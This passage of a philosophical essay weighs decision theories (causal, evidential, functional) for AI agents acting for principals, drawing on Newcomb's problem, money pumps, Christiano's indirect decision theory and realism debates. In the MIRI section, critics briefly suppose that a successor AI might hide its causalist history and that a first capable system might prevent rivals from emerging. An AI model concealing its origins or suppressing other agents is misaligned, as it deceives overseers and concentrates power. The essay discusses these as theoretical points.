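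If the light is on, for example, paying indicates that the box certainly contains the cheque, while not paying leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice. Before seeing the light, an evidentialist agent doesn't want to end up paying $3,000 for a box it could take for free, so it accepts an offer to hide the light for $2,000. It then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causalist agent looks at the light, ignores it, and gains $1,000 on average. The predictor had no influence on the contents of the box, so evidentialists can't say that causalists had better opportunities. They can blame the loss on a failure to stick to a good plan, but EDT itself recommends abandoning that plan.

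### Judging a theory by its results

Greene thinks the one-boxers have asked a good question but that EDT is the wrong answer to it. He draws on a game described by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives no reason to choose one answer over the other. People who choose at random win half the time, but most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule available is a rational rule, whatever its rationale. Greene proposes to judge decision theories the same way, by their average results in thought experiments, and calls theories that do well on this test *success-first* theories.

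An experiment on Newcomb's problem could vary either the agent's act or its decision theory. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, the opaque box has the same contents in both conditions, and taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory, the predictor's forecast changes with it, and agents with a one-boxing theory end up much richer. Greene thinks causalists are running the first experiment and one-boxers the second, and that someone who cares about causes can consistently run the second.

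Greene then makes the opaque box in Newcomb's problem transparent. Followers of CDT still take both boxes, and followers of EDT now do too, because they can see the contents. The predictor expects this and usually leaves them $1,000. People whose theory recommends taking only the one box, even when they can see what is in it, usually find a million dollars there. EDT's success in the original problem therefore doesn't generalise. EDT also does badly in the smoking lesion, where no one's decision theory affects who has the lesion, so followers of a theory that recommends abstaining only miss out on the pleasure of smoking. So Greene wants a theory that recommends smoking in the lesion case and taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem.

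The test is fair only if the rewards depend on what people choose and not directly on which theory they hold. A demon who kills causalists doesn't show that CDT is a bad theory, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment doesn't work. Greene argues that Newcomb's predictor meets this condition, because he rewards anyone he expects to one-box, whatever their reasons.

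Greene isn't satisfied with any of the existing theories he examines in detail. The philosopher Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", for example, sticks to plans that were best when she made them. But if she first hears about the prediction when someone offers her the boxes, she has no plan to stick to, so she takes both. Greene suggests that FDT might do better, but leaves the question open.

Greene's proposal suits the choice of which agent to hire or build, but it fits less well once the agent faces the boxes. If the box is transparent and the predictor is 90% accurate, an agent that always takes just the one box will take a box it can see is empty about one time in ten. Wells calls such behaviour insane and thinks everyone agrees. Greene would reply that the theory behind it leaves its followers with about nine times as much money. He also limits his experiment to effects that come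 after an agent could have adopted its theory. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent existed, the experiment would test whatever produced the agent.

### A requirement that doesn't depend on taste

Arguments that everyone should maximise expected utility are the best model for the kind of argument the correctness view needs. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences among gambles fit the expected utility formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The axioms don't restrict what people can want. *Transitivity*, for example, requires only that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.

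Defenders of the axioms argue that anyone who violates them can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. She has juice, and pays a cent to swap it for coffee, a cent to swap the coffee for tea, and a cent to swap the tea for juice. She now has the drink she started with and is three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. She is worse off by her own standards, so the argument doesn't depend on which drink is actually better.

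The important axiom for attitudes to risk is *independence*. If two options share a possible outcome with the same probability, that outcome shouldn't affect which option is better. Kate, with her cautious risk function r(*p*) = *p*², violates this axiom. Suppose she values $5 million at 2, $1 million at 1, and getting nothing at 0. She is about to draw one of 100 tickets, 89 of which pay $1 million. If she draws one of the other 11, she can choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

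Before the draw, she would rather not gamble, because a plan to take the certain million is worth 1 to her and a plan to gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.99. But if she draws one of the eleven tickets, the gamble will be worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, and she'll take it. She can foresee this, so she is willing to pay $1,000 before the draw to have the gamble withdrawn. She then has $999,000 for certain, when she could have had $1 million for certain by not gambling. Nate, if he maximises expected utility and values the sums as she does, wants to gamble both before and after the draw and has no reason to pay.

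According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Peter Hammond generalised this kind of argument by showing that only someone who fully conforms to expected utility theory can always plan to carry out whichever course of action looks best at the start. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) claims that arguments of this type for transitivity and independence are compelling. If they succeed, Kate is making a mistake, not just being more cautious than Nate, and an agent that copies her risk function will waste $1,000 of her money. The stance view would also lose its best example of a disagreement in which both sides are rational.

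Those who think Kate is rational can say that she should make a plan and stick to it. McClennen and others defend such "resolute" choice, which would save her the $1,000. The Encyclopedia questions whether this makes sense, because by the time she draws one of the eleven tickets, she prefers the gamble, and it's hard to see why she should choose against her own preference. Another reply is that paying to restrict one's later choices can be wise. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. But Kate has the same utilities and risk function throughout, so it's harder to justify her payment as protection against a corrupted future self.

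In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who both argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference but denies that it is necessary. The dispute is therefore over whether a foreseeable loss of this kind proves that someone's preferences are defective, or whether a cautious person may reasonably accept it.

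Even if the axioms bind everyone, they don't determine which boxes the agent should take. CDT and EDT both multiply utilities by probabilities and add up the results, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given. But the theorem suggests that a proof that one theory is required would present a case in which followers of the other foreseeably lose by their own standards. Wells's problem with the light is an attempt at such a proof against EDT. Arif Ahmed offers a case against CDT. Death has predicted whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for you there. For $1, you can let a coin choose your destination, and Death can't predict the coin. Half of those who pay survive, while almost everyone else dies. Yet Greene notes that it isn't clear that CDT recommends paying, because a trip to Damascus seems to have the same effects whether or not a coin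 chose it. He also sketches a reply for the causalist. If CDT treats the two cities as tied, as Joyce holds, she has to break the tie somehow, and the coin is less likely than a predictable method to send her to the city where Death is waiting.

### What a mistaken theory could cost an AI system

A further argument for the correctness view applies when the agent is an AI system. It comes from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and from the computer scientist Wei Dai. According to Dai, the early worry was that a very capable system with the wrong decision theory could be catastrophic even if it had the right goals. It might give in to threats from distant parties that it could reason about but never contact, lose a race in which each side tries to commit first, or fail to cooperate with other AI systems.

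Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player follows a theory like FDT and will refuse any offer below $9.99. A causalist proposer treats this as a fixed fact, so it offers $9.99 and gets one cent for its principal. Yudkowsky thinks the proposer is wrong to ignore why the second player holds out. The second player predicted that the proposer would give in, and would have had no reason to hold out against a proposer that wouldn't. If a system managed all of its principal's dealings this way, other systems could take almost everything she stood to gain from them.

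The usual argument for getting the theory right in advance is that a causalist system, even one capable enough to notice that it was losing, would correct its theory by causalist standards. It would replace itself with a successor that keeps commitments, because keeping them affects predictions that others have yet to make. But it would see no benefit in a successor that responds to predictions already made, or that cooperates with copies it can't influence. People at MIRI call the successor it would choose "son of CDT", and Yudkowsky expects that other systems could exploit it as easily as they could exploit its parent. He concludes that a causalist system won't arrive at FDT by reflecting on its losses.

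Critics reply that another system could exploit the successor only if it knew that the successor descended from a causalist, and the successor might hide its history. The first very capable system might also prevent any serious rival from emerging, which would leave nobody to exploit it. Yudkowsky himself allows that a causalist system could plausibly do a limited job safely if it thought only about a narrow range of nearby things and couldn't freely modify itself. All of these arguments rely on imagined agents, and the harm depends on other agents being able to predict the system very well and being willing to exploit it.

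The people who worry about this also disagree about the remedy. Dai would ideally have an AI system work out decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, but he thinks there is a serious risk that it would do bad philosophy. In 2012, Yudkowsky was sceptical of any plan to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its designers couldn't answer, because they wouldn't know which procedure leads to the right answer. Others close to MIRI say they studied decision theory because the strange recommendations of both CDT and EDT suggested that nobody understood decision-making very well, and not mainly because they feared that someone would install CDT in an AI system.

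The answer to the objection also raises a problem for the correctness view. If capable reasoners who start with different decision theories still disagree in the end, decision theories look more like values than like beliefs that evidence can correct, and some people draw that conclusion. Others reply that people who start with very different probabilities may not converge either, and that this doesn't make probability a matter of taste.

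### Whose correct theory?

The accountant can add up the shopkeeper's takings without imposing anything on her because accountants agree about addition, but decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem. Lewis thinks one-boxers are irrational, while another philosopher's paper is titled *Two-boxing is irrational*. Greene rejects the advice that both CDT and EDT give about the transparent version, and reports that Frank Arntzenius calls people who would take only one box there "insane".

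An agent told to follow the correct theory can therefore act only on the theory that it or its developer believed was correct. A causalist agent and an evidentialist agent that both accept the correctness view will make opposite choices for the same principal, and each will think the other is failing her. Her agent's theory will govern the choices made for her, even though she may know more about the dispute than the agent does. If that theory is wrong, the accountant argument applies to the agent, because it was supposed to serve her ends and has used a method that doesn't.

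A defender can reply that experts in other fields also disagree and still have to act. A doctor should prescribe the treatment she believes is best, even if some colleagues prefer another. But doctors can usually run a trial and agree beforehand on what would count as success. Causalists and evidentialists already agree on how Newcomb's problem would turn out but disagree about what the result would prove. A doctor who knew that many colleagues considered a treatment harmful would also normally tell the patient before prescribing it.

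## The case for following what the principal would conclude on reflection

An agent facing Newcomb's problem could explain to its causalist principal why it would take only one box, giving her a chance to change her mind, as a doctor does when explaining a disputed treatment to a patient. But she may be out of reach or lack the time for a long philosophical dispute. On the reflection view, the agent should then act on the conclusion she would have reached had they discussed it.

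The reflection view keeps the appeal of the comparison with the accountant. He can use his total without imposing anything on the shopkeeper, because she would accept it as soon as he showed her the mistake in her own. The view requires only that there be an answer to what this principal would conclude on reflection, even if decision theorists don't agree with one another as accountants do.

### Judging actions instead of worlds

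Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies this idea to AI systems. Christiano starts from a difficulty about values. Some utility function U over possible worlds may describe his preferences, but he doesn't know what it is. He can still define it indirectly:

U(*w*) = how good he would judge world *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection.

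A powerful AI system working for him could then look for the act *a* with the highest E[U | do(*a*)]. But someone still has to decide what "do(*a*)" means and which probabilities to use. Pearl's definition of "do" gives CDT, and conditioning on the act instead gives EDT. Christiano would rather leave the choice to the system, so he asks for a judgement of the act itself:

U′(*a*) = how good he would judge action *a* to be after an idealized process of reflection.

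The agent picks the act with the highest expected U′. In Newcomb's problem, it estimates how good its principal would, on reflection, consider taking one box and taking both. She may judge an act by what it causes or by what it is evidence for, and the agent's designers don't have to decide which she should use.

Christiano admits that this feels like a bit of a cheat. A successful system will still have to reason about what would happen if it did various things, and he acknowledges that redefining its goal won't supply the algorithms for that. But he thinks the redefinition lets its designers avoid committing now to one philosophical account of what the reasoning should compute. He expects the system to be at least as good as he is at whatever work would settle that question.

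Christiano also thinks that U′ is no harder to define than U, and may be easier. Defining U means judging possible worlds, which are so vast that people might have to think for a very long time, and change a great deal, before they could say how good one was. Defining U′ means judging actions, which are more familiar. Judging an action could be just as hard, since it means understanding the action's consequences, but he answers that the imagined judge needs to be only as wise as the system it guides. If an act has a benefit that the system can't foresee, a judge who could foresee it wouldn't help the system to choose. Anyone willing to let a process of reflection determine the whole future must also think it capable of working out the consequences of an action today.

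In Newcomb's problem, it matters that the judge doesn't know more than the agent. Suppose the principal rates each act by the money it brings in, and imagine that she can see inside the opaque box. She will rate two-boxing $1,000 higher whether the box is full or empty. The agent can't see inside, so it has to estimate her ratings. Its estimates will favour one-boxing if it treats its own act as evidence about the contents, and two-boxing if it doesn't. It therefore has to choose between EDT and CDT after all. To avoid this, the principal must judge the act on the information that the agent had. (What the judge knows also matters for Christiano's approval-directed agents, which choose the act that an overseer would rate most highly.)

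Christiano is still unsure whether U′, which scores actions, could help organise a very capable system in the way that "maximise expected U" might. Such a system probably won't list every possible act, calculate a score for each and take the best. It may have to think about how to think, for example, and nobody knows how its parts will fit together. With U, one can imagine a part that gathers information and a part that allocates computing time both working towards better worlds. Christiano considers this uncertainty about U′ the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker one than people often assume, and he isn't convinced that the subject can't be left to an AI system.

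### Acting on a 70% forecast

Suppose the agent knows how its principal argues and is 70% confident that she would come to favour one-boxing on reflection. It thinks she would otherwise remain a causalist. U′ measures how good she would judge each act to be, so to choose between the acts, the agent needs to know how much she would think was at stake, as well as which act she would probably favour. As before, *q* is the probability that a causalist assigns to the opaque box being full.

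| | Rating if she comes to favour one-boxing (70%) | Rating if she remains a causalist (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $900,000 | $1,000,000 × *q* |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 |

If the agent takes these figures at face value, one-boxing comes out ahead by 0.7 × $799,000 − 0.3 × $1,000 = $559,000. One-boxing would still come out ahead if the agent were 99.8% confident that she would remain a causalist. The forecast of her conclusion hardly matters, because the stakes are 799 times as large under one conclusion as under the other.

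Yet it isn't obvious that the agent should weigh the two sums dollar for dollar, even though the principal cares only about money. The $799,000 is the difference between two forecasts of her wealth, while the $1,000 is the difference that the agent's act makes to it. A causalist accepts the forecasts but sees no reason in them to take one box. The agent's 70% confidence in one-boxing doesn't settle how to weigh a forecast dollar against a dollar its act adds. If it gives the two conclusions equal stakes, it takes one box because that conclusion is more likely. If it gives the causalist's conclusion more than 7/3 times the stake of the other, it takes both boxes.

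Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what people should do if they are unsure which moral theory is true. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that one should weight how strongly each theory favours an option by one's confidence in that theory, "when it is possible to do so". A rival proposal, "My Favorite Theory", is to act on the theory one finds most likely.

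In the original Newcomb's problem, both methods lead the agent to take one box, at least if it compares stakes in dollars. They recommend different choices if the clear box holds $600,000. EDT then favours one-boxing by $200,000, since it values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $700,000, while CDT favours two-boxing by $600,000. My Favorite Theory still leads the agent to take one box. Weighing the stakes leads it to take both, because 0.3 × $600,000 is more than 0.7 × $200,000, even though the agent thinks the principal would probably have favoured one-boxing.

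Comparisons of this kind can support either side. *Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) proposes that decision theory should take uncertainty about decision theory into account, and argues that doing so gives new reasons to prefer CDT to EDT. But *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill et al. 2021) argues that an altruist should act on EDT where the two conflict, even if she has significantly more confidence in CDT. If many other people's decisions correlate with hers, her choice is evidence about what all of them will do, which raises the stakes under EDT.

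A defender of the reflection view could leave this comparison to the principal's reflection too, including whether dollars are the right common measure. But the agent has to choose before the principal has reflected, so it would have to guess her answer here as well.

### A standard that remains the principal's

Unlike the stance view, the reflection view lets the agent override what its principal now believes, but only because she would conclude otherwise on reflection. Suppose two principals are both causalists now, but on reflection the first would favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem and the second would still favor taking both. An agent that could foresee their conclusions perfectly would take one box for the first and both boxes for the second. On the correctness view, it would have to make the same choice for both principals.

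The reflection view can disagree with both the view that an agent should follow its principal's present decision theory and the view that it should follow the correct one. Suppose that CDT is correct and the principal accepts it, but thorough reflection would turn her into a one-boxer. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following either her present theory or the correct theory would take both boxes, while an agent following the theory she would reach on reflection would take only one.

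The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler define rationality itself in a similar way. In their 2001 book, and again in Gilboa's *Problems in Decision Theory* (2011), someone's behaviour is rational for her if she doesn't wish to change it when an analyst explains it to her without adding new facts. A gambler who regrets a bet because it lost may still have been rational. Someone with circular preferences among tea, coffee and juice was not, if she wants to revise them once a theorist points out the circle.

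The definition helps theorists decide whether to teach a theory or change it. If people change their choices once they understand the theory, it makes sense to teach it to them. If they understand it and still don't change their choices, the theorists should change the theory. The definition also has an odd consequence, which Gilboa accepts. Suppose two people make the choices that Allais described, and a theorist explains to both of them why these violate the independence axiom. If one understands and wants to change her answers, but the other can't follow the explanation, then by this definition the first person was irrational and the second was rational.

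In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) restricts the test to analysis that the person could have carried out when she made the choice. Perfect chess play follows logically from the rules, but nobody needs to feel embarrassed about falling short of it, because nobody can work it out. The causalist principal already knows that one-boxers bring home more money. If she is not embarrassed when someone takes her through the calculation again, her two-boxing is rational for her. An evidentialist who knows the dominance argument and is not embarrassed by it passes too. Unlike Gilboa's test, idealized reflection could include arguments that neither of them would ever have thought of, and these might change either one's mind.

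Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, refine the idea by giving each decision maker two preference relations. One covers *objectively* rational choices, which she could convince any reasonable person are right. The other covers *subjectively* rational choices, which nobody could convince her are wrong. Objective rationality leaves many questions open, and she still has to answer them. Neither one-boxing nor two-boxing looks objectively rational at present, since reasonable people reject each, but one-boxing could be subjectively rational for some people and two-boxing for others.

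The essay *Rational choice* describes an argument that might move a causalist by her own standards. On this argument, someone is irrational if her choices could lead her, through a series of decisions, to an outcome she wouldn't have picked from all those available at the start, because she can see for herself that something has gone wrong. In one of the essay's examples, an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, one of which contains $100. A reliable predictor put the $100 in B if he expected the agent to take A, and in A if he expected it to take B. If he expected it to take the envelope, he tossed a coin to choose the box. A causalist always takes a box, because the chances of finding the money in A and in B add up to 100%, so at least one box is worth $50 or more to her. But she can foresee that she will probably pick an empty box, so she accepts if someone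 offers to bind her to the envelope beforehand.

She would therefore bind herself to an option that she would reject in a straight choice. The essay says that its main definition covers only choices without uncertainty, so the example gives her a reason to doubt CDT but doesn't refute it. Even if she abandoned CDT over this example, she wouldn't have to accept one-boxing. She could look for a revised theory on which she would take the envelope here and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that predicts what its principal would conclude has to predict whether she would keep CDT, revise it or accept one-boxing.

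### When reflection has no single result

Her conclusion might depend on which arguments she heard first. If she began with "Why ain'cha rich?", she might become an evidentialist and later treat Wells's problem with the light as a curiosity. If she began with Wells, she might decide that following EDT wastes money, and then accept Lewis's explanation of why one-boxers are rich. She could reach either conclusion without making a mistake or missing an argument.

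*On the limits of idealized values* discusses this kind of indeterminacy as one of several problems for the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value. There may be many idealized versions of her, and they may want different things. The essay concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, this view can't supply the privileged and authoritative standard that some people hope for.

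So the agent's 70% confidence could mean two things. The principal might reach the same conclusion by any reasonable route, and the agent is unsure which conclusion that is. More research should then bring its confidence closer to 0% or 100%. Or she might reach one-boxing by 70% of the routes and two-boxing by the rest. Research won't change that split, and it's unclear why the agent should follow the conclusion that more routes lead to.

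One reply is to let the principal choose how she would reflect. She could say which arguments she wants to consider, whose advice she trusts and how long she would like to think, and the agent could predict what she would conclude. *On the limits of idealized values* itself ends up close to this view, since it allows people to choose how much authority to give to different processes. But this brings the reflection view closer to the stance view, because her present choice of a process determines which theory the agent follows. A defender of the reflection view can accept that, because people often know whom they would want to consult before they know what they think, and a principal who chooses a process may still be surprised by its result.

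Even with a fixed route, her reflection may never settle. She might find one-boxing convincing in one decade and two-boxing in the next. The dispute among philosophers is only weak evidence that this could happen, because it shows different people disagreeing, not one person failing to make up her mind. U′ helps a little because it requires a judgement about an action, and she could settle on one without settling on a theory. She might never decide between EDT and FDT, for instance, but both favour one-boxing. If she keeps changing her mind about whether to one-box, the agent needs a rule for when to stop her imagined reflection, and again the best candidate is a rule that she would accept now. If there is no such rule, the agent has no reflective verdict to follow and might as well use her present theory.

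When the principal is a company or a government, it may be unclear whose reflection counts. Gilboa notes that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is rational in his sense, since the test requires explaining an analysis to someone and seeing whether she regrets her choice. A company's directors might reach different conclusions, and the agent would then need a rule for combining them.

### Acting before the answer is known

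The agent has to act while it is still working out what its principal would conclude. It may have to decide whether to spend her money on research, whether to delay a deal, or what to do about two boxes in front of it. These are also choices under uncertainty, so it needs some way of making them.

Christiano answers that the system should behave sensibly in the meantime, as he would himself. People who have never made up their minds about Newcomb's problem manage this, since most of their choices don't depend on it. U′ applies to the agent's search for what its principal would think as well as to its final choice. If the only way to find out were to spend all her savings, the agent could predict that she wouldn't approve.

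The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a more explicit arrangement in *Superintelligence* (2014). Designers could give a system an interim decision theory to use while it searches for the one they would have wanted it to have after careful reflection. The interim theory might be simple and ignore esoteric considerations, and the system would replace it once certain criteria were met.

This works best if the agent doesn't face unusual cases like Newcomb's problem in the meantime. There, a simple theory that ignored the link between the agent's choice and the prediction would have the agent take both boxes, even if it was already 70% confident that its principal would come to favour taking one. The interim theory could also affect the search for a replacement. A system that judged every proposal by causalist standards might settle for "son of CDT", the successor that people at MIRI expect a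 causalist system to choose. Its designers could reduce this risk by setting the criteria for replacement themselves and by having the system avoid commitments that its principal couldn't later undo. But an agent that refuses every irreversible commitment will lose some good deals, and the ability to commit is valuable in some of the negotiations where the theories disagree.

Maximising expected U′ is also a decision rule, and not everyone accepts it. It averages over the verdicts the principal might reach, weighted by probability, so it is neutral about the risk of getting her verdict wrong. On Buchak's theory, a cautious person could reasonably want an agent that gave more weight to the worse possibilities. Christiano's proposal puts off the choice between CDT and EDT, but it already contains an answer to the question that divides Nate and Kate.

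### If she reflects well and is still wrong

Defenders of the correctness view will object that even excellent reflection can end in error. If one-boxing is right and the principal would still be a causalist after a thousand years of thought, the agent will take both boxes for her and probably bring back $1,000. That would be a mistake even if she could never see it, just as a shopkeeper who overcounts her money has less than she thinks even if no one can convince her of the error.

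One reply is to idealize the principal further. If she would miss the truth because she is impatient or can't follow a proof, the agent should consider what she would think without these limitations. This gives a better result than Gilboa's test does for a person who learns nothing from the theorist. But if "ideal" comes to mean "able to recognise the correct theory", her reflection no longer affects which theory the agent follows, and the agent is following the correctness view.

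The other reply is that a theory has no authority over her choices if she couldn't be persuaded of it under good conditions. *Rational choice* starts from this thought. It seeks a definition of rationality that gives irrational people a reason to change, which they can recognise as a reason if they are intelligent enough. The essay admits that this starting point is open to question and doesn't defend it. People will reject it if they think that facts about rationality, like facts about arithmetic, don't depend on what anyone could be persuaded of.

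An agent will rarely believe both that one-boxing is correct and that its principal would reject it after ideal reflection. Its evidence that one-boxing is correct consists largely of arguments, and if it finds them convincing, it will usually expect her to find them convincing too. Its own view can therefore easily bias its forecast of what she would conclude. An agent that has already accepted EDT may be 70% confident that its principal would accept it on reflection, while a causalist agent that knew her equally well would be confident that she wouldn't.

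## Whether there is a fact about which decision theory is correct

An agent relies on the arguments for and against CDT and EDT whether it tries to follow the correct decision theory or to predict which theory its principal would find convincing. But there may be no fact about which theory is correct. A causalist principal is mistaken if one-boxing is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, but not if there is no fact about which choice is rational. In that case, there is also no theory for the agent to follow on the correctness view.

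### If there are no facts about what one should do

Normative realists think there are facts about what people should do or believe, and anti-realists deny this. Some anti-realists, called error theorists, think every claim about what someone should do is false. Others, called non-cognitivists, think sentences about what someone should do don't make claims at all. On their account, "You should maximise expected utility" means something like "Hurrah for maximising expected utility!"

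Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, points out that anti-realism applies to decision theory as well as to ethics. If there are no facts about what anyone should do, then none of CDT, EDT and FDT is correct. He was writing for the rationalist community, a loose group around the website LessWrong that includes people at MIRI. Many of its members seemed to him to reject realism while also arguing that CDT and EDT are wrong and some newer theory is right. He compares this to an atheist keenly following theological debates about which god is the true one. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a new theory of instrumental rationality, but Garfinkel reads Yudkowsky's earlier writing as anti-realist. That writing treats whether one-boxing is associated with having more money as a real question, but denies that there is a further question about whether it is "reasonable".

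Garfinkel doesn't quite call himself a realist. He finds it hard to say what sort of property "being what one should do" could be, and harder still to explain how anyone could detect it. He thinks the philosopher Sharon Street's version of this worry basically works. Natural selection shaped human intuitions without selecting for their accuracy about what people should do, so they would be accurate only by a remarkable coincidence. But he also thinks that anti-realism undermines itself, because if it is true, it can't be true that anyone should believe it.

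A realist might try to make these facts less mysterious by defining "should" in ordinary terms, but an objection from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes this difficult. In Garfinkel's illustration, a dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize. The prize is a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The expected pleasure outweighs the torture by a trillionth of a lollipop, so a theorist who favours maximising expected value tells him to accept, while one who favours caution tells him to refuse. If "he should accept" just means "accepting maximises expected value", then the cautious theorist has misunderstood a word, and the two have no substantive disagreement. Similarly, evidentialists would hardly accept that causalists are right about Newcomb's problem just because "rational"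 is defined as "having the best expected effects".

### Ways to keep arguing

Wei Dai replied to Garfinkel that few people in the community deny every normative fact. In his experience, more are realists about rationality but not about morality. As an example of a fact about rationality, he suggested that there may be a right set of probabilities to start from before seeing any evidence. Someone with these views could think that two-boxing is irrational without thinking that anyone has a moral duty to respect a principal's wishes. Garfinkel answered that nearly all the standard arguments against moral facts work equally well against facts about rationality, so anyone who finds it mysterious that stealing should be wrong ought to find it just as mysterious that two-boxing should be irrational.

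Rob Bensinger of MIRI cited a 2016 survey in which 1,953 LessWrong readers chose among five views of moral statements. Only 14.6% chose error theory or non-cognitivism, and Garfinkel conceded that his impression of the community might have been skewed. The most popular answer, with 39.5%, was *constructivism*, the view that the truth of a moral statement depends on whether an agent would accept it after rational deliberation. The survey asked about morality rather than decision theory, but a constructivist about decision theory could hold that the correct theory for each principal is the one she would accept after deliberating. The reflection view and the correctness view would then recommend the same thing.

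The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks much advice doesn't depend on normative facts. For example, "If you want to get to the bakery, you should turn left here" is a statement about streets, and "If you want money, take only the opaque box" might similarly be a statement about boxes.

Garfinkel answers that some advice of this form goes beyond the facts it relies on. Suppose someone argues that people who want to understand the world should revise their probabilities by Bayes's rule, because its users converge on the truth if they have unlimited experience and computing power. A critic could accept the mathematics but reply that people have short lives and should use a more cautious rule. The two would agree about what Bayes's rule does but disagree about whether to use it. Advice about Newcomb's problem seems more like this than like directions to a bakery. Causalists and evidentialists agree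 about both of the factual claims that the advice to take one box could express. Both accept that people who take one box usually end up richer, and both deny that leaving the second box behind would add to what the agent gets.

An anti-realist can also be interested in decision theory without thinking that any theory is true. Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, finds it rewarding to work out how causation matters to the things he cares about. Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist should bother, when she could do whatever seems reasonable in each case. Gloor's enjoyment doesn't give other people a reason to do the same. But anyone who hands her choices to an agent has a more practical reason to want a principle, because the agent can't consult her intuitions.

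Joe Carlsmith favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but says that his conviction starts to bypass the debate about what is "rational". When he imagines facing the boxes, he is deciding what to do, and he doesn't also need to settle which choice is "rational". This works well for someone choosing for himself, but an agent acting for a causalist can't explain itself to her so easily. If it leaves the $1,000 behind and tells her that it was simply deciding what to do, she can ask why its decision should count for more than hers.

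### The same answers to every factual question

Garfinkel's main reason for thinking that the dispute needs normative facts is that the two sides agree about all the others. He asks three questions about Newcomb's problem:

1. How much money will an agent most likely receive, given that it takes one box?
2. Would the agent get more if it took both boxes and everything else at the time, including the contents of the boxes, stayed the same?
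3. Would the agent get more if it had been born a two-boxer and everything else at the time of its birth stayed the same?

He thinks almost everyone answers "a million dollars", "yes" and "no", so he can't see what factual question remains. People may prefer one-boxing to two-boxing, as they may prefer tennis to football, but that isn't a disagreement about a fact.

This doesn't show that anti-realism is true. Two people can agree about everything that happened when someone told a lie and still disagree about whether it was wrong. A moral realist thinks one of them is mistaken, and a realist about rationality can say the same about people who disagree over the boxes. Garfinkel says only that normative facts would make sense of the debate, which might still turn out to be empty.

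But if there is a further fact, no agent can discover it by observation. Playing Newcomb's problem a million times would teach an agent a lot about the predictor, but nothing more about which choice is rational. The agent would have to rely on arguments and intuitions, which Street's objection calls into question.

### Keeping score

Judging decision theories by how well their followers do, as the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument does, requires a way to score results. Dai, who has worked on theories in the same family as FDT, warns that "the person who tends to win" isn't well defined. Whoever wins the most may just be lucky. Garfinkel gives the example of a $1 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning slightly more than a billion dollars. Buying it maximises expected winnings, but the buyer will almost certainly lose. So the score has to use some kind of expectation, and causalists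 and evidentialists calculate expectations differently.

The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "this theory does better" could mean. Some of them resemble Greene's two experiments, which vary either the agent's act or its decision theory. One could instead compare the people who actually take one box with those who actually take two, a comparison on which EDT does best, or imagine changing the beliefs of the programmer who wrote the agent's program. The post concludes that once someone specifies exactly which comparison they mean, there is nothing left to debate. It likens arguments about decision theories to arguments about the best programming language.

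In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Garfinkel notes that the best algorithm depends on whether we imagine that only one player was born with a different algorithm or that both were. With the payoffs from the twins' dilemma, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects compare as follows.

| What one imagines changing | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
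| One player's program, while the other player cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One player's program, while the other player defects | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both players' programs | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting pays $1,000 more if we imagine only one program changing, but cooperating pays $999,000 more if we imagine both changing. The payoffs don't determine which change we should imagine.

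FDT's defenders can reply that following FDT doesn't always mean cooperating. A player who follows it and knows that the other player's choice isn't linked to hers will defect, so she too gets the extra $1,000. She cooperates only if the choices are linked. But the players then need to know which choices are linked in the relevant sense, and the three theories differ on which sense that is.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" dilemma. A dilemma is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that dilemma. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his referee report for a philosophy journal, Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the truth of this claim varies with the meaning of "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. If it means something more like causal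 dependence, causalists will reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks FDT's supporters have tailored that reading to their theory.

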